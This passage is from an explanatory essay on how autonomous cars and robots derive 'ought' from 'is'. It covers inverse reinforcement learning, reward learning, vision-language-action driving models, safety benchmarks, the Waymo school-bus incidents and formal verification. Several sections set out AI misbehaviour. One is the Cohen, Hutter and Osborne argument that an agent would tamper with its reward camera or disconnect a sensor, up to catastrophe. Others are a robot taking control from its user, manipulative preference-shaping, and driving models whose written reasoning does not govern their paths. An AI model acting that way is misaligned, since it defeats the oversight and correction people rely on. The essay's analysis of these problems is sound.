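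Schwarzer and colleagues accept the 2018 theorem and try to get around it. They collect behaviour from tasks in which the reward is already known, and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The network does not need a theory of human error. If people reliably point at a cup when they want it, the network learns that pointing at something means wanting it. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the network's predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. The network scored close to the maximum on a test based on flawed behaviour, and did well on simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for objects or moves them.

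In the coast road example, we could ask some drivers to get to work quickly and others to enjoy the view, and record which routes they take. If those who want a view take the coast road, the perverse explanation looks unlikely. This improves on guessing about human error because it uses evidence, but that evidence includes the known rewards, which behaviour alone didn't supply. The method also requires people to behave when the network is in use as they did during its training. They may not, because drivers who are told what to want for an afternoon may behave differently from drivers who have wanted it for years.

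### When people behave badly

Even if a machine could infer perfectly what people want, acting on that might still be wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn conversation from people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages. Tay's replies reproduced the way those people talked quite accurately, and Microsoft shut it down.

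The problem would remain even without the trolls. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", which is how people act against their own moral beliefs without noticing. They favour their own group, judge themselves generously and overlook misconduct that profits them. Suppose the drivers in some city brake later for pedestrians in poor districts, though most of them might be ashamed to learn that they do. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a lower *L* for those districts, and a car that adopted it would put poor people at greater risk.

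A developer could train the machine on the judgements of moral philosophers instead, but studies have found that philosophers' intuitions about cases are about as vulnerable to irrelevant factors as other people's. To select the philosophers or drivers with good judgement, the developer needs a standard of good judgement. Kim and colleagues argue that getting this standard from the same kind of data would be circular.

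One could instead add the premise "machines ought to have our values no matter what". Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but ask what facts could justify the premise. Hume's law implies that no facts could entail it. The better objection is that the premise is implausible, since hardly anyone believes that machines ought to copy our prejudices. A more plausible premise is that machines ought to have the values we would keep if we knew how we actually behaved, but no camera has recorded those values.

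### Does assuming a utility function only move the gap?

Designers can answer that they never meant to derive values from data. They assume that a person has a utility function and use the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri replies that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because the assumption is a normative commitment, though it looks like a modelling choice.

Spizzirri also thinks the assumption is false. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, so if Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely. A designer can keep several scales separate, but the machine still has to act, and whatever makes it choose one action over another combines those scales.

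Spizzirri is right that the gap between is and ought has moved, but this is less damaging than it sounds. Hume's law means the gap can't be removed, and it is better in a sentence people can read than hidden in data. Berlin's argument is more worrying for a machine that governs a city than for one that brakes a car. A car needs only a defensible trade-off between hard stops and collisions, which it can have even if nobody knows how to weigh mercy against liberty.

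The best practical reply to Spizzirri is that a stated assumption may be good enough if people keep correcting the results. Suppose engineers publish their assumption that drivers' errors are random and the resulting *L* of 150. A psychologist then points out that drivers overestimate small risks, and residents of a poor district complain that cars brake late there. The engineers revise *L* in response. People revise speed limits and drug doses in the same way.

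The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building correction into the machine's goal, an idea described in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023). The machine's task is to achieve people's objectives, but it is never certain what these are, so it has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. A car built this way wouldn't assume that the man loves the coast road. It might suggest the motorway one morning and see whether he objects. The car would still have to assume something about how his objections relate to his wishes, but if it keeps asking, it can discover that it has misunderstood him.

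Wright and Sparks object that what people want may not be good, and Stuart Russell acknowledges this. They would prefer a machine that considers which ends there is good reason to adopt. That machine would need a standard for good reasons, so their proposal also needs a value premise, and a more ambitious one.

Spizzirri accepts that updating is the right direction, but argues that present methods only replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Each correction is another fact about what somebody approved, and between corrections the machine pursues a fixed target. Spizzirri wants a machine whose values, including the concepts it uses to understand them, develop through continuous interaction with people. Spizzirri concedes that nothing can solve Hume's problem in the philosophical sense, and that values formed in this way might drift away from ours. We would again need a standard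 to judge whether a change in the machine's values was drift or growth.

Spizzirri also says that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. The practical reply can therefore still work in cases like the car's, provided that people notice the mistakes, that no mistake is too terrible to make even once, and that those harmed can complain, which a pedestrian killed because *L* was too low can't do.

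The machine must also not interfere with the people who correct it, because the more it influences their behaviour, the less it can learn from that behaviour about what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the products and infers that they like the products. They add that a robot that aimed to serve an irrational person's preferences could have a reason to take control away from that person.

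### The number on the box

A machine that receives a reward doesn't have to interpret anybody's behaviour, so rewards are supposed to avoid some of these difficulties. But the reward has to reach the machine somehow, which makes it another sensor reading.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* uses a magic box to illustrate the problem. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a machine chooses its actions to maximise the number the camera reads. The designers hope the machine will make the world better.

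Suppose a box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera reads that number and sends it to a machine as its reward. In all the machine's experience, the reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so "make the world good" and "make the camera see a high number" fit the past data equally well. The machine can test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the camera and the box. If the world is at 0.3, the box still displays 0.3, but the camera reads 1 and the machine receives a reward of 1. The machine then learns that its reward follows the camera and that it no longer needs the box to get a high reward.

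The test can have only one result, because the machine receives every reward through the camera. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues more generally that an agent which learns its goal from observations can't separate the message from what the message is about. If we send a large reward to show that we are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

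Our car could have the same problem. Suppose engineers penalise it in training whenever a bumper sensor records an impact. The rules "don't hit people" and "don't let the bumper sensor record an impact" both fit every training run in which the sensor worked. But if the sensor misses slow impacts, or the car can disconnect it, the car could follow the second rule and still hit people. The engineers know which rule they meant, but the training data don't contain that information.

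Cohen and colleagues think that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in its own reward and that the result could be catastrophic. It could always use more energy to make the camera's reading a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, until no energy was left for us. Their argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead in a world it doesn't fully understand, can tamper with its reward, has no strong built-in belief about which explanation of its reward is right, and can beat people who try to stop it. It also assumes that the agent acts to get future rewards. A car whose training has ended may not do this. It may brake well because penalties once shaped its policy, without trying to avoid penalties now.

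A designer could remove the reason for tampering by having the machine predict what the world will be like after each plan and score that prediction with a fixed function. The machine would then gain nothing by covering the camera, since it can predict that the world will still be at 0.3. But the fixed function is a utility function, which the magic box was meant to save the designer from writing.

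## Learned systems that go from camera images to action

In some cars, a single neural network takes in camera images and puts out steering and braking commands. These cars have no utility function, no braking rule and no list of objects with probabilities. The network computes each command by combining the brightness of the pixels with millions or billions of stored numbers. It may never form the kind of statement that Boyles's argument is about.

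The network "derives" its commands only in the sense that it computes them from camera images. Hume's law doesn't directly apply to this computation, because a brake command is neither true nor false. But the command can still be good or bad, and we can ask why the network produces it instead of another.

### Thermostats and hens

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. At 18 degrees the strip touches a contact and switches on the heating. The closed contact could mean "the room is cold" or "heat the room". It seems to mean both, with no step between them where anyone could add a premise.

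In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) describes signals that work this way and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Millikan starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list and an inventory. The shopping list directs, so if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. The inventory describes, so if it doesn't match, the mistake is in the inventory. A hen's food call does both, because its function is to bring the chicks to a place, and it works properly only if there is food there. The chicks presumably come without first forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat and working out what to do.

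In Millikan's view, the call is more primitive than a description or an instruction, not a combination of them, because an animal can't use plain facts without goals and some way of combining the two. The separate world model and utility function that Hall recommends would then be a late refinement, and a machine can act without them.

This doesn't get round Hume's law. Chicks come when called because, over many generations, those that came were better fed. That explains their behaviour, but they also come when a farmer imitates the call to catch one for the pot. In the thermostat, the value is in the wiring. If we connect the same strip to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already cold, and we can't determine which machine to connect by measuring the temperature.

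Philosophers disagree about how widely Millikan's idea applies. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the theory of meaning behind it would make every representation both describe and direct, which removes much of the reason for a special kind that does both. Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a state directs only if its contribution to an outcome can be separated from any particular behaviour. A driver's intention to reach the hospital passes, because the driver can keep it and take another route if a road is closed. A thermostat's contact probably fails because it can only close one circuit, though somebody still chose to connect it to a boiler.

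### What an end-to-end driver copies

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) contrasts older driving systems, which have separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, with "end-to-end" systems, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into motion. Engineers usually train end-to-end systems by imitation. They record camera images and what a human driver did next, then adjust the network until its output is close to the driver's actions. They introduce the value premise, "drive as these people drove", when they choose the recordings and define "close".

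Suppose the recordings include a hundred clips that resemble our car's view of the shape at 30 metres. In seventy of them the driver carried on, and in the other thirty the driver braked at 7.5 metres per second squared. If the engineers train the network to minimise the average *squared* difference between its braking and the drivers', its best output is the mean, 2.25 metres per second squared. None of the drivers braked at that rate, and the car would still reach the shape at 34 kilometres an hour. If the engineers minimise the average *absolute* difference, the best output is the median, which is zero, so the car drives on. If they train the network to reproduce the full range of the drivers' behaviour and then sample from it at random, the car brakes hard three times in ten.

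The images and the drivers are the same in all three cases. The engineers chose only a statistical measure of error, but that choice determines whether the car brakes.

None of these measures includes pedestrians either. Steering a metre too close to a person counts the same as steering a metre too close to an empty verge, unless somebody gives it more weight. An engineer could estimate the network's implied *L* by running it on thousands of images and noting when it brakes, but the number isn't written down anywhere. NVIDIA accepts that imitation is only a proxy for the real aim of pursuing the expert driver's goals.

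In another of Millikan's examples, a parent who tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers" both describes what people do and prescribes it. Millikan suggests that people grasp many social roles this way, without distinguishing what one does from what one is supposed to do. A network trained only by imitation never learns to distinguish them. A child can later ask whether what everybody does is right, but the network has no other standard to compare it with.

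### Concluding and being moved

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argues in *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011) that ethical behaviour is very hard to automate because it requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. His model of an ethical dilemma is temptation, as Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain in their *Introduction* to the part of the book that contains his chapter. A man finds a wallet, knows that he ought to return it and wants to keep the money. A program could conclude that the wallet ought to be returned, but it would lack any wish to keep the money. McDermott attributes such dilemmas to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, and thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone will build a machine complex enough to act morally or immorally.

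Critics reply that few ethicists would define a dilemma like this, because the difficulty is usually that we don't know which action is right. The reply seems correct, and a woman who returns the wallet without being tempted to keep it has surely acted well. But McDermott's example does show the difference between concluding that one ought to act and being moved to act. A program that prints "the car ought to brake" on a screen, with no connection to the brakes, reaches the conclusion without acting on it, while an end-to-end network makes the car brake without concluding anything. Newer driving models write out a reason before they move the car, so we can ask whether the reason affects the movement.

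### From pixels to sentences to a path

These newer systems are called vision-language-action models. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, an encoder first turns images taken by several cameras at several moments into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The model also receives the car's recent motion and any navigation instructions. It then writes a short explanation that links something in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is on the crossing. Next, it produces a coarse code for a path, which a separate decoder turns into 64 points, ten for each second of travel. Every stage can draw on all the earlier ones. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which our car would travel about a metre and a half.

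Values enter this system at several points in training. People and software prepared example explanations, matching each one to what a driver had done, and the model learned to imitate them. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, good paths, and agreement between the two. On difficult cases, planning was up to 12% more accurate than in a version that produced only paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning also raised the explanations' quality scores by 45%, but another AI model assigned those scores.

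*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google's robots use two models. A reasoning model monitors the room, plans the steps of a task and directs a second model, which controls the robot's body. The reasoning model can also stop the robot if somebody comes too close. This lets engineers test decisions about what the robot should do separately from the robot's skill with its hands.

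### Who decides which instructions are bad?

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built a set of such tests called ASIMOV. For one part, they took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, used an AI model to suggest something dangerous to add, and used an image generator to add it. The AI model then generated a job for the robot and some instructions. The model under test has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not. For example, an instruction to pick up a chainsaw from the table and cut off a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing away dinner. Another part consists of questions based on American hospital records of injuries.

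The validation sets contain 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them. The right answer to a labelled question is therefore the one those people preferred. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that what is desirable is subjective and can vary from person to person.

The study also tested "robot constitutions", lists of rules in plain English that a model reads before it answers. An AI model wrote many of the rules from the dangerous pictures, including one against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. To improve a rule, a model invents a situation in which following it would go wrong, amends the rule to cover that situation, and repeats. These amendments raised one constitution's agreement with the human labels from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than with human-written constitutions or none.

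Like GRACE's defaults, a constitution is a value premise that people can read and change. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review each one before a robot uses it, and they don't recommend a single constitution for everyone, because laws and customs differ.

The score of 84.3% doesn't separate errors of perception from errors of judgement. A model that lets the butler use the chainsaw may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and judged its use acceptable. Many of the questions don't test perception, since swinging a chainsaw around is dangerous in any room. Sermanet and colleagues therefore collected 59 more scenes by hand in which the answer depends on the picture. For example, whether "place finger under this" is harmless depends on what "this" is. A wrong answer about such a scene is more likely to be an error of perception, because hardly anyone disputes that crushing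 a finger is bad.

A cleaner test would give a model the same scene as a picture and as a written description. Failing only with the picture would point to a problem with perception, while failing with both would point to a problem with judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduces a second version of ASIMOV, reports that models from around September 2025 tended to score lower on images and video than on text. This suggests that perception was a large part of the problem, but the comparison isn't exact because the parts of the test also ask different questions.

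In the same tests, every model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine what it saw with physics and the limits of the robot's body. One such constraint is that each arm can carry only 10 kilograms. A robot that tries to lift a 15-kilogram box has probably misjudged the weight, which isn't a disagreement about ethics.

Models have improved since then. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the reasoning model it released in July 2026 improved significantly at following safety instructions and in tests of how it responds to people nearby. Benchmarks have also become more demanding. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that asking a model to accept or refuse an instruction isn't enough, so it also asks the model to decide whether a robot should recover from a problem by itself or hand over to a person. Human and AI reviewers check both what is visible in each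 scene and which decision is safe.

The choice of judges matters even more for *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of physical social norms, because people in different countries agree far more about chainsaw safety than about how close to stand to a stranger.

### Does the written reason steer the car?

A driving model could also understand a scene but fail to act on it. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about why a car behaves as it does. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian on the kerb isn't affecting the car but would if they stepped out, and a parked car makes no difference. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four models did worse than chance. An AI model drafted the analysis of each scene, and human annotators corrected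 46% of the drafts. The questions are about causes, so a model can answer them incorrectly without being wrong about what ought to be done.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models how the car's path would change if the scene were different. Models that answered more questions correctly didn't predict these paths any better. With so few models, the study could have detected only a strong relationship, but the result does mean that a model's good explanation is poor evidence that its path will be good.

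In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) suggested a reason for this. They trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. They proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. But comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model's path depends on what it has just written.

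Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly by editing the text in four models, using two sets of scenes, one of 799 and one of 349. They let a model write its reasoning, then edited it, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". The model then produced a path from the edited text and the original images. Because any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

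| Model | Effect of deleting the text (% of camera effect) | Effect of rewriting the decision (% of camera effect) | Paths that went the way the original text said |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19 | 8 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7 | About 0 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 15 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1 | 19 | 71 of 155 |

(The figures for AutoVLA and ORION are from the larger set of scenes.)

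AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but rewriting the decision has less effect than deleting the text. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both depend on the images, so the text matches the path without controlling it.

In Alpamayo-1.5, the content of the text has more influence. Telling the model to do something else moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for blanking the cameras. Yet when the model's own text mentioned left or right, the path ended on that side only 46% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This result may exaggerate the mismatch, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a lorry may be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later, or may end up further right because the road bends that way.

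The version of Alpamayo-R1 in the table was trained only on examples, without the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA used to make explanations and paths agree. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, and its path responds more consistently to changes in the text, but it was no better at following the direction stated in its own text.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text does depend on the camera images. But the path didn't always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed.

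Suppose our car writes "there may be a person ahead, so I ought to brake" and then drives on because the sentence had too little influence on its path. This differs from McDermott's temptation, since the car had no interest of its own in driving on. Language models' written reasoning can be unreliable in general, but here the consequence is physical. An engineer could correct the value premise in the text without making the car any safer.

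### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty driverless Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the taxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

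The question is the "if" part of a rule such as "if a school bus has active signals, stay stopped". If the taxi was following a rule like this, the rule was right and the taxi applied it correctly to the answer it received. The mistake was in the description, which a human supplied.

Somebody also had to decide how much weight to give an assistant's "No". Suppose the taxi's cameras had made it 90% likely that the signals were active, and that assistants are right 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability would still be 32%. Waiting takes a minute and driving on might kill a child, so on these figures the taxi should have stayed where it was. A design that always follows the assistant's answer therefore also contains a value premise. When the NTSB released these findings on 3 March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

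Investigators can use the taxi's question to trace the error to a particular step. If a single network had controlled the accelerator directly from the images, they would have had to work out whether it had missed the signals or learned to ignore them.

Earlier incidents seem to have had a different cause. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 and that the Austin school district had documented 19 cases by December. In one, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet, a taxi passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Waymo blamed a software issue that could let its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. A car that slows for a bus has presumably detected it, and Waymo's description is consistent with two errors after that point. The software may have lost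 track of the signals, which would be an error about the facts, or it may have had the wrong conditions for moving off, which would be an error in the rule.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed a November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that it refused a request to suspend service around schools. Texas requires every driver to stop, but Waymo compared its cars with other drivers. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a car could be better than human drivers and still pass school buses often. A network trained to copy that morning's traffic would have learned to pass the bus.

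## Checking that a machine's conclusion is justified

The taxi in Austin seems to have applied a good rule to a false answer. Another machine might perceive the scene correctly but apply a bad rule, or reach the right conclusion and then do something else. It therefore takes four checks to tell whether a machine's decision is justified.

| What to check | What counts as success | How our car could fail |
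|---|---|---|
| The description is true | Of the shapes that the car scores at 2%, about two in a hundred are people | It scores children in dark coats at 0.1% |
| The value premise is right | There is good reason to prefer the car's threshold to the alternatives | Somebody set the threshold at 50% |
| The conclusion follows | The conclusion can't be false if the description and the value premise are true | A programmer typed "less than" instead of "more than" |
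| The action matches the conclusion | The car brakes whenever it concludes that it ought to | The brake line leaks |

A single bin bag doesn't prove that a score of 2% was wrong, so the accuracy of the car's description depends on what a large number of shapes turn out to be.

Checking whether the conclusion follows is much easier than checking anything else in the table, because it requires no knowledge of the road and no opinion about ethics. The step from a 2% chance and a 1% braking rule to "the car ought to brake" is short, but computers can check far longer arguments. A proof checker is a program that checks a proof line by line and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules of logic. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that language models can safely write such proofs even though they sometimes produce nonsense, because the checker rejects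 any invalid proof. The checker is itself a small program that people have verified.

These proofs can now be very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof had 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. A sceptic doesn't have to read Claude's proof to accept it, but does have to trust the checker and confirm that the statement Claude proved is Fermat's Last Theorem.

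### Every state of a small program

A program that draws one valid conclusion may still draw an invalid one later, so engineers can use model checking to find out whether it always draws the conclusion its rule supports. A model checker works through every state that a simplified version of the program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in each.

Suppose the decision program in our car receives the chance that the shape ahead is a person, in whole percentages from 0 to 100, its distance in whole metres from 0 to 100, and whether a lorry is close behind. The program also stores whether it has already responded to the shape. That makes 101 × 101 × 2 × 2 = 40,804 states. The checker starts from the state in which the car sets off, tries each possible next reading, and stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already examined, so it doesn't have to follow every one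 of the endlessly many orders in which a journey can pass through the states.

The property might be "if the chance of a person exceeds 1% and no lorry is close behind, the car brakes". The checker could find a sequence in which the car brakes at 2%, releases the brakes when a lorry comes up behind, and then, after the lorry drops back, carries on towards the shape because its memory shows that it has already responded. A test driver might never meet these events in this order. Waymo's description of cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on suggests such faults are worth looking for.

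Louise Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to ethical decisions in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Their program had explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and its designers gave it an ethical policy for ranking plans. The checker confirmed that the program always chose the available plan that the policy ranked most ethical, given its beliefs. Model checking does not test whether those beliefs are true or the ranking is right. An unmanned aircraft that mistakes a playground for an empty field can choose the highest-ranked plan and still land on children.

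### Proofs about software already in use

Model checking becomes harder as programs grow, because each extra value a program stores multiplies the number of possible states. One more 64-bit number multiplies it by about 18 billion billion. For larger programs, engineers can instead write a proof that covers all inputs, as algebra covers all numbers without trying each one.

In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) that verified code was still expensive enough to be rare in production. Five months later, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that it had worked with a company called Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs share).

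The libraries already had "fuzz tests", programs that feed a library vast numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers turned these tests into formal specifications that cover every input up to 64 megabytes, rather than a sample. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and, while doing so, found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

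EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that compiled programs always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The model does not include manufacturing faults in a real processor.

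One can also write the requirement "does not crash" without knowing what a library is for. A library that turned every photograph into a grey rectangle could meet it, and so could a braking program that never applied the brakes. OpenNET mentions a more demanding proof from the same project, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. Claude could compare the program with that standard, which defines the correct format exactly, but the highway code is far less exact about when to brake.

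A formal proof establishes only that a program conforms to its specification, on the inputs and machine that the proof covers. This is very useful because it rules out errors like the mistyped "less than". But if the specification has a threshold of 50%, a flawless proof guarantees that the car will drive on towards a shape with a 40% chance of being a person. Kleppmann expects that once machines can write the proofs, the difficulty will move to stating what the program ought to do.

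### What people mean and what they write down

An engineer might write the rule "if the probability of a person within 40 metres exceeds 1%, brake hard" with people in the road in mind. The rule also applies to people on the pavement, so a car that follows it perfectly will brake hard at every bus stop where someone is waiting. The engineer could change "within 40 metres" to "in the car's path", but then a child running towards the kerb doesn't count until she steps off it. "In or about to enter the car's path" is better, but the car must then predict what the child will do, and somebody has to decide how likely she must be to step out before the car brakes.

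Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the "semantic gap". They give three causes: the environment is too complicated and changeable to describe in full, the system is complicated and may change as it learns, and people hand over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement. A driverless car needs a written definition of when a pedestrian is "about to step out", which a human driver does not, and it needs an instruction for every situation, including those in which no safe option is left.

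With machine learning, engineers can train a network on examples instead of writing a specification. Burton and colleagues think this moves the gap to a later stage instead of closing it. The engineers no longer have to say exactly what they want before training, but afterwards they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour is what they wanted, which is hard to do without saying exactly what that was.

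A machine's conclusion is harder to check when it is an ethical one. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues say that nobody has found a formal or even semi-formal property that everyone accepts as the mark of an ethical machine. They consider this no great obstacle to building such machines, but it does make it harder to write requirements for them.

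Two of the paper's four authors, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, propose a way to get proofs of ethical behaviour all the same. People first choose an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, such as the laws of war. A theorem prover then proves that particular actions are or aren't ethical, and the machine acts on those proofs. Since the proofs start from the chosen theory, they can't show that it was the right choice.

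Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also argue that it is incoherent to call a learned program unfair without a stated definition of fairness that a good number of ethicists accept. That seems too strong, because a girl whose brother always gets the bigger slice of cake can see that this is unfair without a definition. But they are right that one can't prove a program is fair until "fair" is defined.

Nallur, by contrast, wants machines to be able to break rules, as people sometimes do to help others. Suppose our car is waiting at a red light and can only let an ambulance behind it through by creeping over the stop line. If engineers have proved that the car never crosses a stop line on red, they have also proved that it will block the ambulance. They could add an exception for ambulances, but only if they foresaw the need for one.

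Burton and colleagues recommend checking the value premise by "reflective equilibrium", the back-and-forth between cases and principles that Carlsmith describes. A team that favors a 5% threshold might work out that the threshold implies a collision with a person is no worse than twenty hard stops, and lower it. This method can expose a premise that its own supporters wouldn't accept on reflection, but it can't guarantee that another team with different starting convictions will reach the same number.

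The usual engineering standards can miss a bad value premise. ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by a vehicle's malfunctions. A car that doesn't react until the chance that a person is present reaches 50%, because its specification sets that threshold, is not malfunctioning. The standard does require a "safety case", an argument from evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe in the conditions it is meant for. Burton and colleagues say that a driverless car's safety case has to justify the remaining risk, and they call for public discussion of what level is acceptable. Measuring the remaining risk does not settle whether it is acceptable, which is a normative question.

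Designers can also narrow the gap by giving the car less to do. They can restrict it to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, with no overtaking, or to a few city districts with very detailed maps. They can use learned components only for limited tasks and compare their output with that of other sensors. Traffic lights can transmit their state by radio, so that the car doesn't have to judge their colour from an image. These measures make the specification easier to complete, but the car can't take customers everywhere, and the extra components cost money.

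### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

To prove that a pedestrian detector works, an engineer would need a specification such as "for every image that contains a pedestrian, report a pedestrian". A proof checker can't use this until somebody defines "image that contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel brightness. The definition would have to include a man in a wheelchair and a pair of legs under an umbrella, but exclude a shop-window dummy and a cyclist on a poster. Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write this definition, and the labelled images used in training are only examples of how it would apply.

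Engineers can prove only narrower claims about perception. For some networks, they can prove that changing the brightness of the pixels in one particular image by less than 1% will not change its label. Such proofs are useful because learned detectors can be erratic. Burton and colleagues describe a network that scores part of a video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to us, it scores the same object as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign. A car that brakes for anything scored at least 1% likely to be a pedestrian would brake in both frames, but a car that acts on the likeliest label would treat the pedestrian as a road sign in the second. A proof of stability would rule out such a jump for small enough changes to the first image. But if the network had already mislabeled the pedestrian as a road sign, the proof would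 guarantee only that it makes the same mistake after those changes.

A proof about the rest of the car can therefore show only that the car brakes when it should if the probability is accurate. Engineers can't prove that the probability is accurate, but they can test it. They might collect 10,000 shapes that the detector gave a 2% probability of being a person and check what each one was. If the probabilities are accurate, about 200 will be people, and 95% of such samples will contain between 173 and 227. Labeling the shapes is fairly easy, because the car usually gets close enough to identify them.

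A detector that passes this test may still be wrong under particular conditions. Suppose 80% of the shapes come from daytime journeys, and 1% of those are people, while 20% come from night journeys, and 6% of those are people. The overall proportion is 2%, so the detector passes. But at night, a car with a threshold of 5% will drive on because the detector reports 2% when the true proportion is 6%. The engineers can find this error by testing day and night separately, but they also have to think of rain, fog, children and people pushing bicycles. As they divide the data more finely, each group contains fewer shapes, so the test provides weaker evidence about it.

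### Three million trials

One could skip the separate parts, test the whole car and count how often it does the wrong thing. Suppose its true failure rate is *f*, so that it fails in a fraction *f* of situations like those in the test. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The chance of *n* trials without a failure falls to 5% when the failure rate *f* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. "95% confidence" means that if the rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean run of that length would happen at most one time in twenty. At this confidence level, it takes a hundred clean trials to show that the rate is below about 3%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a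 million.

If the car fails once along the way, the engineers need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. If they change the software in response, they have a different car, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

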